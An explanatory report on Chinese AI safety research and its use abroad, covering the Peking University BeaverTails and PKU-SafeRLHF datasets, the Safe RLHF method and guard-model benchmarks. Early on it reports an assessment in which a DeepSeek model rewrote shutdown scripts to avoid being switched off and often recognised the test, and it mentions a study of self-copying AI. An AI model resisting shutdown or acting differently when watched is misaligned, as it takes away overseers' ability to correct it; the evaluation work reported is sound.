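# Chinese AI safety research, datasets and risk frameworks: who uses them outside China

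## What the Chinese safety work is and how to tell whether it is used

Chinese universities, laboratories and state-linked institutes publish a good deal of research on the safety of artificial intelligence (AI). It includes datasets for training models to refuse harmful requests, tests of dangerous capabilities, frameworks for managing risk and analyses of Chinese policy. Much of it is in English and freely available, so researchers and officials outside China can easily use it. It is harder to establish whether they do, because download counts, citations and reports of meetings are all imperfect evidence.

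The Chinese word *anquan* means both "safety" and "security". *The State of AI Safety in China* (Zhou, Ng and Tse, 2024), a survey from the Beijing organisation Concordia AI, uses "safety" for protection against harmful consequences such as accidents and misuse, and "security" for protecting AI systems from attack. A Chinese document on AI *anquan* may deal with either, or with political content. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) describes Chinese evaluations that range from checking for outputs harmful to China's national image to checking whether a model will advise on making dangerous chemicals.

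### The technical terms

Many safety datasets are meant for a training method called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). After its first training, a language model only continues text and has no settled tendency to help people or avoid harming them. To train it to do so, developers collect pairs of answers to the same prompt and ask people which is better. These labelled pairs make up a preference dataset. The developers then use it to train a second model, the reward model, to give each answer a score *r*. They usually assume that people prefer answer A to answer B with probability 1/(1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))), so equal scores mean an even chance and a two-point lead means about an 88 percent chance. Finally, they adjust the language model until its answers earn high scores, usually with a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model. The human labels are the expensive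 part, so a free preference dataset can save developers money.

A guard model is a separate classifier that reads prompts, answers or both and labels them safe or unsafe, so that the operator can block the unsafe ones. It also needs labelled examples, and the same dataset can sometimes be used to train both the guard model and the model it protects.

Guard models matter less once a developer releases an open-weight model, meaning one whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. Whoever downloads the model can leave the filters off. Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026) compares the behaviour of an open-weight model from the Chinese company DeepSeek with and without added guardrails. The model rewrote shutdown scripts to avoid being switched off in 40 percent of the relevant cases without guardrails and in 12 percent with them. Concordia also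 found frequent signs that the model recognised this type of test as a test, so the exact percentages should be treated with some caution.

Shutdown resistance is a frontier risk, which is a severe risk from the most capable general-purpose models. Frontier risks include help with weapons or cyberattacks and loss of human control. Researchers often measure them with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks for comparing models.

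### Who produces the work

Three universities come up repeatedly. At Peking University, the PKU-Alignment group, whose researchers include Yang Yaodong, develops preference datasets and a variant of RLHF that scores helpfulness and harm separately. At Fudan University in Shanghai, a language-processing group works on making models "unlearn" things and on the safety of models that use software tools. Fudan researchers also wrote a much-discussed 2024 study of AI systems that copy themselves. Tsinghua University in Beijing has several technical groups, including one led by Huang Minlie, and a policy institute led by Xue Lan, who advises China's State Council.

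These are academic groups, but Chinese universities are closer to the state than most Western ones. Singer and colleagues note that university presidents are generally Communist Party officials and that research priorities stay in line with national objectives. Funding can still come from elsewhere. Tsinghua's College of AI opened an AI safety hub in July 2026. The host of the US podcast Cognitive Revolution, who attended the launch, recounts in *Nathan Goes to China* that the organisers said the funds came from neither the government nor the university. He guessed that they came from philanthropy.

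Shanghai AI Laboratory, directed by Zhou Bowen, has produced a safety benchmark (SALAD-Bench), a risk management framework and a series of model tests, although safety is not its stated focus. *Chinese AI Safety Institute Counterparts*, by the Western think tank IAPS, classes the laboratory as government-backed and lists its main aims as supporting the Chinese AI industry and making technical breakthroughs.

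Concordia AI, which co-wrote that framework, is a social enterprise, a business with a public purpose. Its founder, Brian Tse, is a former investment banker. He was also a policy affiliate of the Centre for the Governance of AI, a British research organisation, according to SCAI's *Brian Tse* (2025). Zhou and colleagues state that no government or political group funds Concordia, and disclose consulting fees from companies in mainland China, Hong Kong and Singapore. DeepSeek paid for the 2026 assessment of its model. Concordia says that DeepSeek could not revise or veto the findings and that the fee did not depend on them.

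Two other producers are state bodies. The first is the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a public institution under the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology. IAPS judges that CAICT's leading role in the national AI industry alliance probably gives it a good deal of influence over companies. CAICT runs safety assessments that companies can register their models for. It also collects voluntary safety commitments, which 22 companies had signed by July 2025, according to Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025).

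TC260 is the cybersecurity committee of the Standardization Administration of China. Concordia's newsletter *AI Safety in China #26* describes it as the country's primary standards body for AI and reports that it has set up a working group on AI safety. TC260's AI Safety Governance Framework had reached version 3.0 by September 2026. Unlike university papers, texts from CAICT and TC260 may indicate to foreign readers what Chinese companies will have to do next.

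Tsinghua, CAICT and Shanghai AI Laboratory belong to the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), a coalition that debuted in Paris in February 2025 as China's counterpart to other countries' AI safety institutes. Singer and colleagues found that it mainly represents China abroad and does not test models itself, although some of its members do. Its relation to the government was unclear when they wrote, but a month later an official of China's main economic planning agency said publicly that its founders had acted "with the support of the government".

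### How much work there is

The usual figures for China's output of safety papers come from Concordia's database. Zhou and colleagues counted nearly 15 frontier safety papers a month over the six months to spring 2024, up from an average of 6 a month over the previous seven months. EconoTimes' *China's AI Safety Output Rises, but Independent Funding Remains Unclear* (2026) cites Concordia's July 2026 report for counts of around 36 papers in June 2025 and 57 in April 2026. The host of Cognitive Revolution took a similar figure of 50 to 60 a month from the database's website.

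On those numbers, monthly output nearly quadrupled in two years. According to the podcast's show notes, it has risen more than tenfold since 2023, but that assumes a starting point of "a couple of papers a month", which is hard to reconcile with Concordia's earlier average of six a month for most of that year.

The 2024 count included published papers and preprints that had a "substantial contribution from Chinese authors" and studied large models or AI models for scientific research. It excluded safety papers on smaller models, even relevant ones, which probably lowers the figure. The author criterion raises the figure by including work with ties to the United States. The 11 "key" research groups in the 2024 survey include Microsoft Research Asia, which belongs to an American company, and the safety work that the survey credits to ByteDance Research came from staff in the United States.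 A group qualified as "key" if one of its researchers was among the last two or three authors, who usually guide the work, on at least three of the papers. By 2026 Concordia listed 28 such groups, 20 of them at universities, and Shanghai AI Laboratory had co-authored about one paper in ten.

Concordia is part of the field it counts. It helped write the Shanghai framework, its staff contributed to the technical report that followed, and it sells advice and evaluations to AI companies. It therefore has some reason to find that Chinese safety research is large and growing. However, its database is open, so sceptics can check the titles, and it has at times been strict, as when it raised its standard for key groups in the 2024 edition and dropped five from its previous list. The upward trend seems real, but the exact count depends on the definition of safety research, and the rise may partly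 reflect the growth of research on large models in general.

Comparisons with other countries are much less reliable. The podcast host asked AI models how many safety papers the United States, or the English-speaking world, produces in a month, and got answers between 50 and a few hundred. He also called paper counts a crude measure. EconoTimes points out that they leave out money and jobs, and that nobody has published a figure for what China spends on AI safety research.

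### Four grades of use

Uptake, as distinct from output, means the use of a work by people at institutions outside China. It ranges from slight familiarity with the work to doing something differently because of it.

At the lowest grade, people abroad have noticed the work by reading it, translating it or attending a presentation. Maxwell (2026) reported in *Chinese AI Safety Group Visits Bay Area to Discuss Risks of Advanced AI* that a Concordia delegation briefed technical staff and other employees at OpenAI's San Francisco headquarters in October 2026. Jeffrey Ding, an American scholar, translated part of a CAICT safety report into English in *ChinAI #343*. A translation is better evidence than a briefing because it shows that someone worked through the text, whereas a briefing shows only that people attended. The list of attendees also often comes from the visitors. Concordia itself,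 for example, reported briefing more than a dozen organisations on its 2023 survey, including the Brookings Institution and Google DeepMind.

The next grade is citation. Singer and colleagues, writing for an American think tank, cite SALAD-Bench to show that Chinese scientists were studying catastrophic risks, which did not require running the benchmark or judging its quality. Many citations involve even less engagement, such as one name in a list of ten, perhaps copied from an earlier paper's references. Others are hostile. A raw total includes all of these, along with self-citations and citations from other Chinese groups, so judging what a citation is worth requires reading the sentence it appears in.

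Work gets a higher grade when someone outside China trains a model on the dataset, runs the benchmark or builds an analysis on the data. The podcast host's use of Concordia's database to estimate Chinese research output is a modest example. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* mentions a clearer example of Chinese use of foreign work, in which Shanghai AI Laboratory ran evaluations on Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's testing software. The equivalent for Chinese work would be a British laboratory running SALAD-Bench on its own model.

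Download counts are a poor measure of this kind of use. The public totals on dataset-hosting sites don't show which countries the downloads came from. They also don't show how much a dataset is used, because one script can download the same file many times, while a company may download it once and train on it for a year. Papers and model documentation that name the dataset are better evidence, although a company that trains on free data may never mention it.

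At the highest level of use, the work changes a decision, so that a developer alters a model or a regulator alters a rule when they would not have done so otherwise. A possible small example is from 2026, when the European AI Office chose 20 organisations, including Concordia AI, for a workshop on what the European Union should require of outside model evaluators. The selection criteria included experience in evaluating such models, so Concordia's tests may well have helped, but they also included thought leadership in AI governance, so the tests may not have been decisive. For weightier decisions, the evidence has to be a document that cites the work as a reason, or testimony from someone who took part. The fact that a rule came after a paper proves little, and the lack of a citation does not rule out influence, because officials seldom publish a list of what they read.

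All four grades depend on who is inside China and who is outside, which can't be judged from names. "Chinese-produced" here means led by an institution in mainland China, whatever the authors' nationality. For example, if a Stanford researcher with a Chinese name and a Chinese first degree cited a Peking University dataset, that would count as uptake abroad, and any dataset she made at Stanford would count as American work. This rule excludes the US-based ByteDance papers, which Concordia counts, and includes work led by Microsoft's laboratory in Beijing.

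Work led from a Hong Kong university does not count as mainland work, and a citation in work from one does not count as use outside China. The Shenzhen campus of the Chinese University of Hong Kong counts as mainland because it is located there.

Papers written jointly by mainland Chinese and foreign partners are labelled "joint", and count as Chinese-produced only where the mainland partner led. If the foreign partner later cites or reuses a joint paper, that is weak evidence of uptake, because the partner already knew the work. International documents raise a milder form of this problem. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, chaired by the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, has an advisory panel with members nominated by more than 30 countries and international organisations, including China. If the report cites a Chinese study, a foreign author may have found it, or a Chinese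 adviser may have pointed it out.

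## How Peking University's safety datasets are made and used in training

The PKU-Alignment group at Peking University has published two large English-language safety datasets. BeaverTails came out in July 2023 and appeared at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, later that year. PKU-SafeRLHF followed in June 2024, according to release notes reproduced by the software index Ecosyste.ms, and its paper appeared in 2025 at ACL, a language-processing conference. Both datasets can be used to train guard models, but their main purpose is to provide training data for Safe RLHF, the group's variant of RLHF.

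*BeaverTails* (Ji, Liu and colleagues, 2023) reports 333,963 question-answer pairs with safety labels, but that figure counts labels. The dataset has 99,734 different pairs, built on 16,851 prompts, and about three people labelled each pair. It also has 361,903 comparisons between answers, made once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. *PKU-SafeRLHF* (Ji, Hong and colleagues, 2025) describes 44,600 prompts, 265,000 question-answer pairs and 166,800 comparisons, so it probably has more distinct material than *BeaverTails*, although it reports fewer pairs. Peking University led the work on *PKU-SafeRLHF*, with co-authors including two people at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology and two at a company, Infinigence-AI.

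### Where the questions and answers came from

Some of the questions in BeaverTails come from red-teaming conversations published by Anthropic, the American developer of Claude, in which people tried to provoke a model into harmful answers. The Peking researchers took the opening question of each conversation and added questions from Safety-Prompts, a dataset from Huang Minlie's group at Tsinghua. Where a question was too short to make sense, they filled in some context.

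Language models wrote 77.6 percent of the prompts in PKU-SafeRLHF. The researchers drafted safety guidelines for each category of harm and picked 30 sample questions of varying severity. They gave these to one of two models, usually Alpaca3-70B, a version of Meta's Llama 3, and asked for three new questions that broke the guidelines, from mildly to severely harmful. The model then added a motive to the question. For example, a bare question about poisoning one's boss became a complaint about docked wages followed by the question.

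Ji, Hong and colleagues present this as a correction to BeaverTails, whose prompts all came from the internet. They argue that relying on that source limited the prompts' quality and diversity and may have left some kinds of harm thinly covered. Model-written questions are easier to spread across categories, but they may not resemble what malicious users type.

All the answers in BeaverTails come from Alpaca-7B, a model that Stanford researchers made by training Meta's first LLaMA model on 52,000 examples of following instructions. Alpaca-7B was convenient because it often gave both harmful and harmless answers to the same question. To get varied answers, the Peking University researchers raised the sampling temperature, which makes a model's choice of words more random, but they later found that this could also produce gibberish.

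The answers in PKU-SafeRLHF come from three Alpaca models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, built on the first, second and third generations of Llama. After each first answer, a model generated ten alternatives. Software kept the three least similar to the first answer and removed garbled text, and the researchers paired one of the remaining alternatives with the first answer. They report 32 percent less garbled or unclear text than in BeaverTails.

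Even the newest of these models is far less capable than those in use in late 2026, which limits what a reward model can learn from the data. A reward model learns from the differences between answers, and with small, early models the difference is often between a flat refusal and ready compliance. A stronger model can do harm in less obvious ways, which a reward model trained only on Alpaca answers may miss.

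Ji, Hong and colleagues defend the choice as practical because a university group can train models of this size on one machine with eight graphics processors. They also had people grade answers from other models, and found that scores from their trained reward and cost models closely matched the human judgements. This is somewhat reassuring, but it doesn't show how well the reward and cost models would score answers from later models.

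### Why there are two labels

AIJet Data, a data-labelling company, supplied about 70 people, chosen from roughly 200, to label BeaverTails in two stages. Each had to match the researchers' answers at least 90 percent of the time on a screening test.

First, a labeller read a question and its answer together and checked them against 14 categories of harm, such as privacy violation, self-harm and financial crime. The pair counted as safe only if it posed no risk in any category. Because the two were judged together, a pair with a dangerous question could still count as safe if the answer removed the risk, whereas a filter that judges only questions would have blocked the question.

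In the second stage, the labeller ranked several answers to the same question, once for harmlessness and once for helpfulness. Under the helpfulness instructions, the labeller was to ignore law and morality and judge answers by whether they would "get the job done".

Suppose someone asks how to secretly read a partner's private messages. Answer A recommends a type of monitoring app and explains how to hide it on the phone. Answer B explains that this is an invasion of privacy and may be illegal, and suggests ways to raise their suspicions with the partner openly. Under the guide, A is more helpful and B is less harmful.

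With separate labels for helpfulness and harm, labellers only describe the answers, and the developer decides how to trade one off against the other later, during training. If labellers were asked only which answer is better, each would have to decide privately how much harm outweighs how much help. Two labellers who agreed completely about both answers could still vote differently, and the reward model would learn from a mixture of their private trade-offs.

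Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Safe RLHF*, had people label the same answers in two ways: with separate labels for helpfulness and safety, and with one overall label. With separate labels, they agreed with each other 69.00 percent of the time on helpfulness and 66.53 percent on safety, compared with 61.65 percent for the overall label. The researchers' approval rate in spot checks was also lower for the overall label, at below 80 percent compared with at least 90 percent for separate labels.

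The earlier test supports the argument for separate labels, but the gain in agreement was modest and didn't clearly carry over to the large release of BeaverTails. Agreement with separate labels in that release was 62.39 percent on helpfulness and 60.91 percent on harmlessness, about the same as with a single label in the earlier test. The comparison is rough because the answers were different.

PKU-SafeRLHF keeps the two separate rankings and adds a single overall preference so that other researchers can compare the two approaches. It expands the list of harms to 19 categories and grades every unsafe pair as minor, moderate or severe. Minor harm needs no outside help, moderate harm requires intervention by the government or professionals, and severe harm affects whole groups and needs a national or international response. Nearly three-quarters of the unsafe pairs are graded moderate, so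 the scale distinguishes between them less than its three levels might suggest.

### How reliable the labels are

During labelling for BeaverTails, the researchers checked at least a tenth of each batch and accepted it only if they agreed with 90 percent of the labels. Early on, they rejected every batch for two weeks. Labellers were doing both stages of the task at once, and they disagreed with the researchers about matters such as whether a factually wrong answer is harmful. Separating the stages and breaking "harmful" into 14 yes-or-no questions raised agreement by about 15 percent. Over two months, agreement rose from between 60 and 70 percent to around 90 percent.

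Those figures measure agreement with the researchers. In the finished dataset, labellers agreed with one another a respectable 81.68 percent of the time on whether a pair was safe, but only a little over 60 percent of the time on which of two answers was better. Random choices would produce 50 percent agreement. If every comparison were equally hard and labellers made independent mistakes, 61 percent agreement would mean that each picked the "right" answer only about 73 percent of the time. Some of the disagreement probably comes from near-ties, such as two polite refusals, and developers can discard doubtful cases because the labellers also recorded how certain they were. Still, anyone who trains on the comparisons should expect a lot of noise.

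For PKU-SafeRLHF, the group addressed this problem by having OpenAI's GPT-4 propose a label for each pair, with reasons. A team of 28 people then made the final judgement. GPT-4 also inspected a fifth of each batch before human inspectors and the researchers checked their own samples. Ji, Hong and colleagues report 82.3 to 88.2 percent agreement among GPT-4, the labellers, the inspectors, the project manager and the researchers.

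The labellers had seen GPT-4's opinion before giving their own, which could explain part of this apparently large improvement. People who start from the same suggestion will agree more often even when it is wrong. The figures also don't separate the easier safety labels from the harder comparisons, so they don't show how much the noise in the comparisons fell.

### Whose judgement of harm

Labellers can also agree and still be wrong, because they can share a bias. Ji, Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their labellers had similar cultural backgrounds, and planned to recruit more widely through the international platforms Amazon Mechanical Turk and Upwork. The 2025 paper instead describes a smaller team of full-time workers, and again lists cultural bias as a concern.

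Much of the labelling guide would be uncontroversial in most countries. Its severity scale draws on American film ratings and emergency management, and on Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. Foreign users have more reason to check the rules on politics. The BeaverTails guide lists "encouraging users to participate in demonstrations" under violence and incitement to crime. It also asks for neutral answers on current politics, including comments on the US president or the Chinese government, and treats strong opinions as unsafe.

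In PKU-SafeRLHF, the national security category covers "subverting the government" and "splitting the country", and "discussing private reactionary topics" is an example of minor harm. An unauthorised, medium-sized protest is classed in the dataset as a moderate harm to public order.

A model trained on these labels could become more reluctant to help with lawful protest or one-sided political argument. Some of the group's results show the same tendency. One of their models listed advantages of restricting access to education when asked, which Dai and colleagues count as a successful attack, and their final model refused the request. A teacher setting a debating exercise might well prefer the list. Because unsafe pairs carry category labels, a developer abroad can remove the political ones before training, though this takes some work and the developer has to know about the problem.

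Most of the harms are also everyday ones, though some of the severe examples, such as releasing a pandemic virus or hacking vital infrastructure, overlap with frontier risks. Neither list has a category for a model that deceives its developers or resists shutdown.

### How Safe RLHF uses the labels

Safe RLHF trains two scoring models. The reward model learns from the helpfulness comparisons in the usual way and gives each answer a score *r*. The cost model learns from the harmlessness data and gives each answer a score *c*, where higher means more harmful.

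The cost model also has to learn the threshold between safe and unsafe answers, because a ranking doesn't show whether both answers are safe or both are unsafe. Dai and colleagues handle this by adding an imaginary borderline answer with a cost of zero. Each "unsafe" label then counts as a comparison in which the real answer is more harmful than the borderline one, and each "safe" label counts as a comparison in which it is less harmful. The same formula that turns reward differences into probabilities applies here, so a cost of +2 means about an 88 percent chance that a labeller would call the answer unsafe, and a cost of −1.5 means about an 18 percent chance.

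The language model then has to become as helpful as it can without exceeding a limit on harm. In the notation of *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025), a later paper that restates the method, the problem is:

maximise E[*r*] subject to E[*c*] ≤ *d*

Here E means the average over prompts and the model's answers to them, and *d* is the limit that the developer chooses. Training algorithms struggle with hard limits, so Safe RLHF uses a standard technique, the Lagrangian method, to turn the limit into a penalty:

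L = E[*r* − λ(*c* − *d*)]

The multiplier λ is the price of harm, in units of helpfulness. Training adjusts the language model to make L larger, and between those adjustments it updates λ by the rule:

ln λ(new) = ln λ(old) + α × λ(old) × (average cost − *d*)

The constant α sets how fast λ changes. When the average cost is above the limit, the bracket is positive and λ rises, so training penalizes harm more heavily. When it is below the limit, λ falls and training can give more weight to helpfulness. Updating the logarithm of λ keeps λ above zero.

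This example uses the settings from the last round of Dai and colleagues' experiment, where λ starts at 1, α is 0.04 and the limit is −3, but the scores are invented. Answer A, the one about the monitoring app, has a reward of 6 and a cost of +2, while answer B has a reward of 2 and a cost of −1.5. The limit affects both answers equally, so only *r* − λ*c* matters for choosing between them.

At λ = 1, A scores 6 − 2 = 4 and B scores 2 + 1.5 = 3.5, so training favours the harmful answer. If the model's average cost over many prompts is +2, which is 5 above the limit, the logarithm of λ rises by 0.04 × 1 × 5 = 0.2, and λ becomes about 1.22. A then scores 3.56 and B scores 3.83, so training favours the safer answer.

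A weakness of this method is that the limit applies to the average cost, so many very safe answers can offset a few harmful ones. In the same example, suppose the model improves until its average cost is −4, well within the limit. The multiplier then falls to 1.16 after one update and 1.11 after two. At 1.11, A is ahead again, by 3.78 to 3.67.

Dai and colleagues would ideally have kept every answer within the limit, but they judged that too difficult for reinforcement learning and applied the limit to the average instead. Setting the limit at −3 rather than 0 in the second and third rounds gave them some margin.

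*Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes two successors that try to improve on the method. HC-RLHF replaces the average with a high-confidence safety guarantee, and RAD constrains the whole distribution of costs. A third successor, SafeDPO, keeps the idea of a safety limit but replaces reinforcement learning with simpler supervised training. The Peking group has extended the original method to models that handle images in *Safe RLHF-V* (2025), which uses the same rule for updating λ.

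### What the experiments found

Dai and colleagues ran three rounds of Safe RLHF on Alpaca-7B, producing Beaver-v1, v2 and v3. In each round they generated new answers, had people label them, trained new reward and cost models, and used those to train the language model. Before the second and third rounds, researchers attacked the latest model and added the questions that had worked to the prompt set.

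The project's labellers judged 53.08 percent of Alpaca-7B's answers to the evaluation prompts harmful, compared with 2.45 percent of Beaver-v3's. Human raters also compared the models head to head, and the researchers converted the results into Elo scores, which are also used in chess. Beaver-v3 scored about 364 points higher than Alpaca-7B for helpfulness and 238 points higher for harmlessness. On the usual Elo scale, it would win about 89 percent of comparisons with Alpaca-7B on helpfulness and 80 percent on harmlessness. Comparisons using GPT-4 as the judge also showed large gains on both.

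These were big improvements for a small open model in 2023, and the gain in helpfulness shows that the model hadn't just learned to refuse everything. But the labellers who judged harm came from the project, and some of the test questions came from the same rounds of attacks as the training questions, so the 2.45 percent measures how well the model learned this team's standards on familiar kinds of question. Ji, Liu and colleagues, who trained a similar model on BeaverTails, published several of its failures, including harmful advice to a user asking about self-harm. These occurred with more random sampling, and lowering the temperature helped a good deal.

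The cost model classified 95.62 percent of test answers correctly in the first round but only about 85 percent in the second and third, perhaps because the researchers' own attacks had made the questions harder. A scorer with that error rate can still help improve a model during training, but it would be unreliable as a filter on its own.

To test whether adjusting the multiplier during training helped, the researchers also tried seven fixed weights on harm, from 0.01 to 100. Very low and very high weights improved results on one goal but worsened them on the other. Weights of 1 and 2 did better, but still fell short of Safe RLHF in GPT-4's evaluations.

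The evidence that separate labels produce better models is less conclusive. In the BeaverTails experiments, GPT-4 preferred the Safe RLHF model to Alpaca-7B 85.57 percent of the time on helpfulness and 82.57 percent on harmlessness. For a model trained on single, mixed labels, the figures were 65.07 and 68.64 percent. But the mixed-label model also used a different training algorithm without the adjustable multiplier, so it isn't clear how much of the gap comes from the labels.

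The 2025 paper has the same problem and finds a smaller gap. After training on PKU-SafeRLHF data, the model based on the first Llama beat its untrained version in 86.5 percent of harmlessness comparisons with separate labels and 86.1 percent with single labels. For the two newer models, the advantage of separate labels was between five and six points. Separate labels also improved helpfulness for all three models, by between three and six points.

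The newer data seems to matter more. In direct comparisons, models trained on PKU-SafeRLHF beat models trained on BeaverTails more than 80 percent of the time on both measures. The group ran this test itself, but it had made both datasets.

### Licences

The datasets from both papers are under a Creative Commons licence, CC BY-NC 4.0, which lets people use and adapt them with attribution but not for commercial purposes. A university can train on them freely, but a company would need the group's permission to use them in a product. A company that used them without permission would have a reason not to mention them in its documentation.

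The software has different terms from the data. Ecosyste.ms' *awesome-llama* index lists the Safe RLHF code under Apache 2.0, which permits commercial use, so a company can apply the method to its own preference data. The index also lists the BeaverTails code repository under Apache 2.0, and someone who checked only that page could wrongly conclude that the data is free for commercial use too.

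## Who uses the Peking University datasets outside China

Teams at Microsoft, IBM and Apple and research groups in Canada, Singapore and Qatar have used BeaverTails, PKU-SafeRLHF or both. Most test guard models on the data. Fewer train models on it, and some researchers use its harmful answers to test whether a model's safety training survives tampering. Papers cited below without an institution come from outside the Peking group, but their lead institutions are unconfirmed and may be in China.

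### Testing guard models

The Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory in Seattle, was an early user. *WildGuard* (Rao, Han and colleagues, 2024) describes a guard model that the institute built with the University of Washington and Seoul National University. The model judges whether a prompt is harmful, whether an answer is harmful and whether the answer refuses the request. To test how well it detects harmful answers, the researchers used four public datasets, including BeaverTails and an early release of the SafeRLHF data.

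The reported scores are F1 scores, which combine the share of harmful answers that a guard catches with the share of answers it flags that are harmful. A perfect guard scores 100. WildGuard scored 84.4 on BeaverTails and 64.2 on SafeRLHF. BeaverDam, the Peking group's own guard model, scored highest of the 12 guards on both, with 89.9 and 72.1. But it scored only 58.4 on HarmBench, a test that doesn't come from the Peking group, while WildGuard scored 86.3.

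BeaverDam was trained on BeaverTails, so it had learned the Peking labelling rules before the test. It led on the Peking datasets but was weak on HarmBench, which suggests that a high score on BeaverTails partly measures agreement with those rules.

In December 2024, IBM used the same two datasets to test the guard models it was releasing. *Granite Guardian* (Padhi, Nagireddy and colleagues, 2024) used 3,021 question-answer pairs from BeaverTails and 2,000 from SafeRLHF. The team wanted public data that differed from its training data, to see how the models performed on unfamiliar material. IBM's larger model had the best F1 score of the nine models on both datasets, at 77.6 and 78.0.

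IBM's human labels came from 18 people in the United States, and the BeaverTails labels came from a Chinese company's staff. Even so, IBM's larger model gave a randomly chosen harmful BeaverTails answer a higher risk score than a randomly chosen safe one about 90 percent of the time. Both groups of labellers probably had similar ideas of harm in most everyday cases.

They may have differed more on politics, where the Peking rules count encouraging people to demonstrate as harmful. Padhi and colleagues treated an answer as harmful if the dataset's makers had marked it unsafe "under their own safety taxonomies", so a guard that allowed advice on joining a protest could lose marks. The effect on the total score is likely to be small, but a developer who tunes a guard to do well on BeaverTails would also tune it slightly towards those rules. *Configurable Reward Model for Balanced Safety Alignment*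 (2026), which lists both Peking datasets among its data, proposes a reward model that adapts to different safety policies.

Several other guard developers have since used the two datasets in the same way. *GuardReasoner-VL* (2025), from the National University of Singapore, introduces a guard for text and images. *AprielGuard* (2025) comes from the American software company ServiceNow, and *FanarGuard* (2025), from the Qatar Computing Research Institute, describes a filter for Arabic language models. *GLiGuard* (May 2026) also uses both datasets as tests.

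The Singapore team's samples are the same sizes as IBM's, 3,021 and 2,000 pairs. Guard developers seem to reuse a set of tests from earlier papers, which saves work and should make results easier to compare. It also means that a dataset can appear in many papers without each team having looked closely at it.

In the case of SafeRLHF, the results are not even comparable. Three of these papers tested Llama Guard 2, a guard model from Meta:

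| Test | *WildGuard* | *Granite Guardian* | *FanarGuard* |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| BeaverTails | 71.8 | 71.8 | 73 |
| XSTest | 90.8 | 90.8 | 91 |
| SafeRLHF | 51.6 | 74.3 | 88 |

The guard's scores barely change on BeaverTails or on XSTest, a test for excessive caution, but they vary widely on SafeRLHF. The most likely explanation is that the three teams used different data under the same name. IBM selected 1,000 safe and 1,000 unsafe answers, while the Qatari team used a full test set of 16,422 pairs. A larger share of harmful answers tends to raise F1, and the Peking group has released more than one version of the dataset. The scores are all for the same guard, so the differences between them don't show progress in guard models.

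Other datasets could replace BeaverTails and SafeRLHF in this role, and most of these papers already report results on several. Rao and colleagues criticised existing public tests, including the Peking ones, for having too few prompts designed to trick a model or covering too little else. Their own test, which *FanarGuard* and *GLiGuard* also use, has 1,725 prompt-answer pairs. The Peking datasets have the advantage of size. The XSTest sample has 446 answers, and the HarmBench sample in *FanarGuard* has 602.

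### Training guard models

Foreign developers have been less willing to train guards on the Peking data. Rao and colleagues assembled their own 86,759 training examples, partly from prompts in Anthropic's red-teaming data, which had also supplied questions for BeaverTails. IBM also started from Anthropic's prompts, had three language models write new answers, and paid the data company DataForce to have people label 7,000 of the resulting pairs. *GLiGuard* reuses the WildGuard training data, with extra labels from OpenAI's GPT-4.1.

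Two American developers went back to an American source that the Peking group had used, although BeaverTails offered hundreds of thousands of finished labels. Rao and colleagues explain that BeaverTails labels only the harmfulness of answers, while they also needed labels for prompts and refusals. They also wanted more adversarial prompts and more questions from real users. For companies, the non-commercial licence may have been another reason.

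Apple trained on BeaverTails, at least for research. In *Disentangled Safety Adapters Enable Efficient Guardrails and Flexible Inference-Time Alignment*, Krishna, Cheng and colleagues (2025) wanted to reduce the computation that guard models need. A conventional guard is a second language model that processes the whole conversation again. Apple's researchers instead attached a small network, called an adapter, to the main model. The adapter uses the main model's internal calculations to classify an answer as safe or unsafe, which adds less than 1 percent to the computation.

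Apple used the smaller release of BeaverTails, with about 30,000 pairs, to train and test its adapters on unsafe answers. Only one person labelled each pair in that release, according to Ji and colleagues, so the adapters learned from individual judgements, with no majority vote to correct mistakes.

Krishna and colleagues measured how reliably each system ranked harmful answers above safe ones, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The best type of adapter scored 0.92 or 0.93 across four main models. Separate guards of a similar size scored 0.89 or 0.90, and full-sized guards, which double the computation, scored between 0.91 and 0.94. The main models scored between 0.57 and 0.86 when asked to judge the answers without any training for the task. Training on the BeaverTails labels clearly helped, though the adapters scored only modestly higher than the small separate guards.

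Apple could probably have reached the same conclusion without BeaverTails. The adapters also beat the small separate guards on hate speech, harmful prompts and invented facts, and the researchers used other datasets for all three. The advantage was far larger for invented facts. WildGuard's training data, which has nearly 38,000 labelled pairs of prompts and answers, would have been an obvious substitute for BeaverTails. When Krishna and colleagues trained models to give safer answers themselves, they chose Anthropic's preference data over Peking's.

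### Preference data for training models

The most substantial foreign use is at Microsoft, which used BeaverTails to train models that it released to the public. The *Phi-3 Technical Report* (2024) and the *Phi-4 Technical Report* (2024), which describe families of small language models, both cite BeaverTails and Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data as sources for safety training. Microsoft modified the public data and added several datasets of its own. It used the same datasets for safety training in three more models in the Phi-3 family.

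BeaverTails made up less than 5 percent of the data in each of Phi-4's two rounds of preference training. All the data on safety and on avoiding invented facts, including BeaverTails, made up only 1 to 5 percent. The smallest Phi-3 model gave significantly fewer harmful answers after safety training, but Microsoft also used Anthropic's data, its own data and repeated attacks by a red team. The reports don't separate the effects, so it is unclear whether Anthropic's dataset would have been enough without BeaverTails or Microsoft would have needed to produce more data itself.

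Phi-4's safety section credits BeaverTails but does not discuss the dataset's non-commercial licence. Microsoft may have had the group's permission, or its lawyers may have concluded that releasing an open-weight model complied with the terms. Either way, the licence did not stop a large American company from using the data and openly acknowledging it.

Academic researchers more often use the datasets to compare training methods. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) investigates how much a model's reward score can rise for a given amount of drift from the original model. It uses prompts from BeaverTails and a reward model trained on comparisons from PKU-SafeRLHF. The simple method of generating many answers and keeping the one with the highest reward came close to the theoretical limit, while three common training algorithms fell short of it. The researchers also ran their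 experiments on summaries of Reddit posts, so their conclusions don't depend on the Peking data alone.

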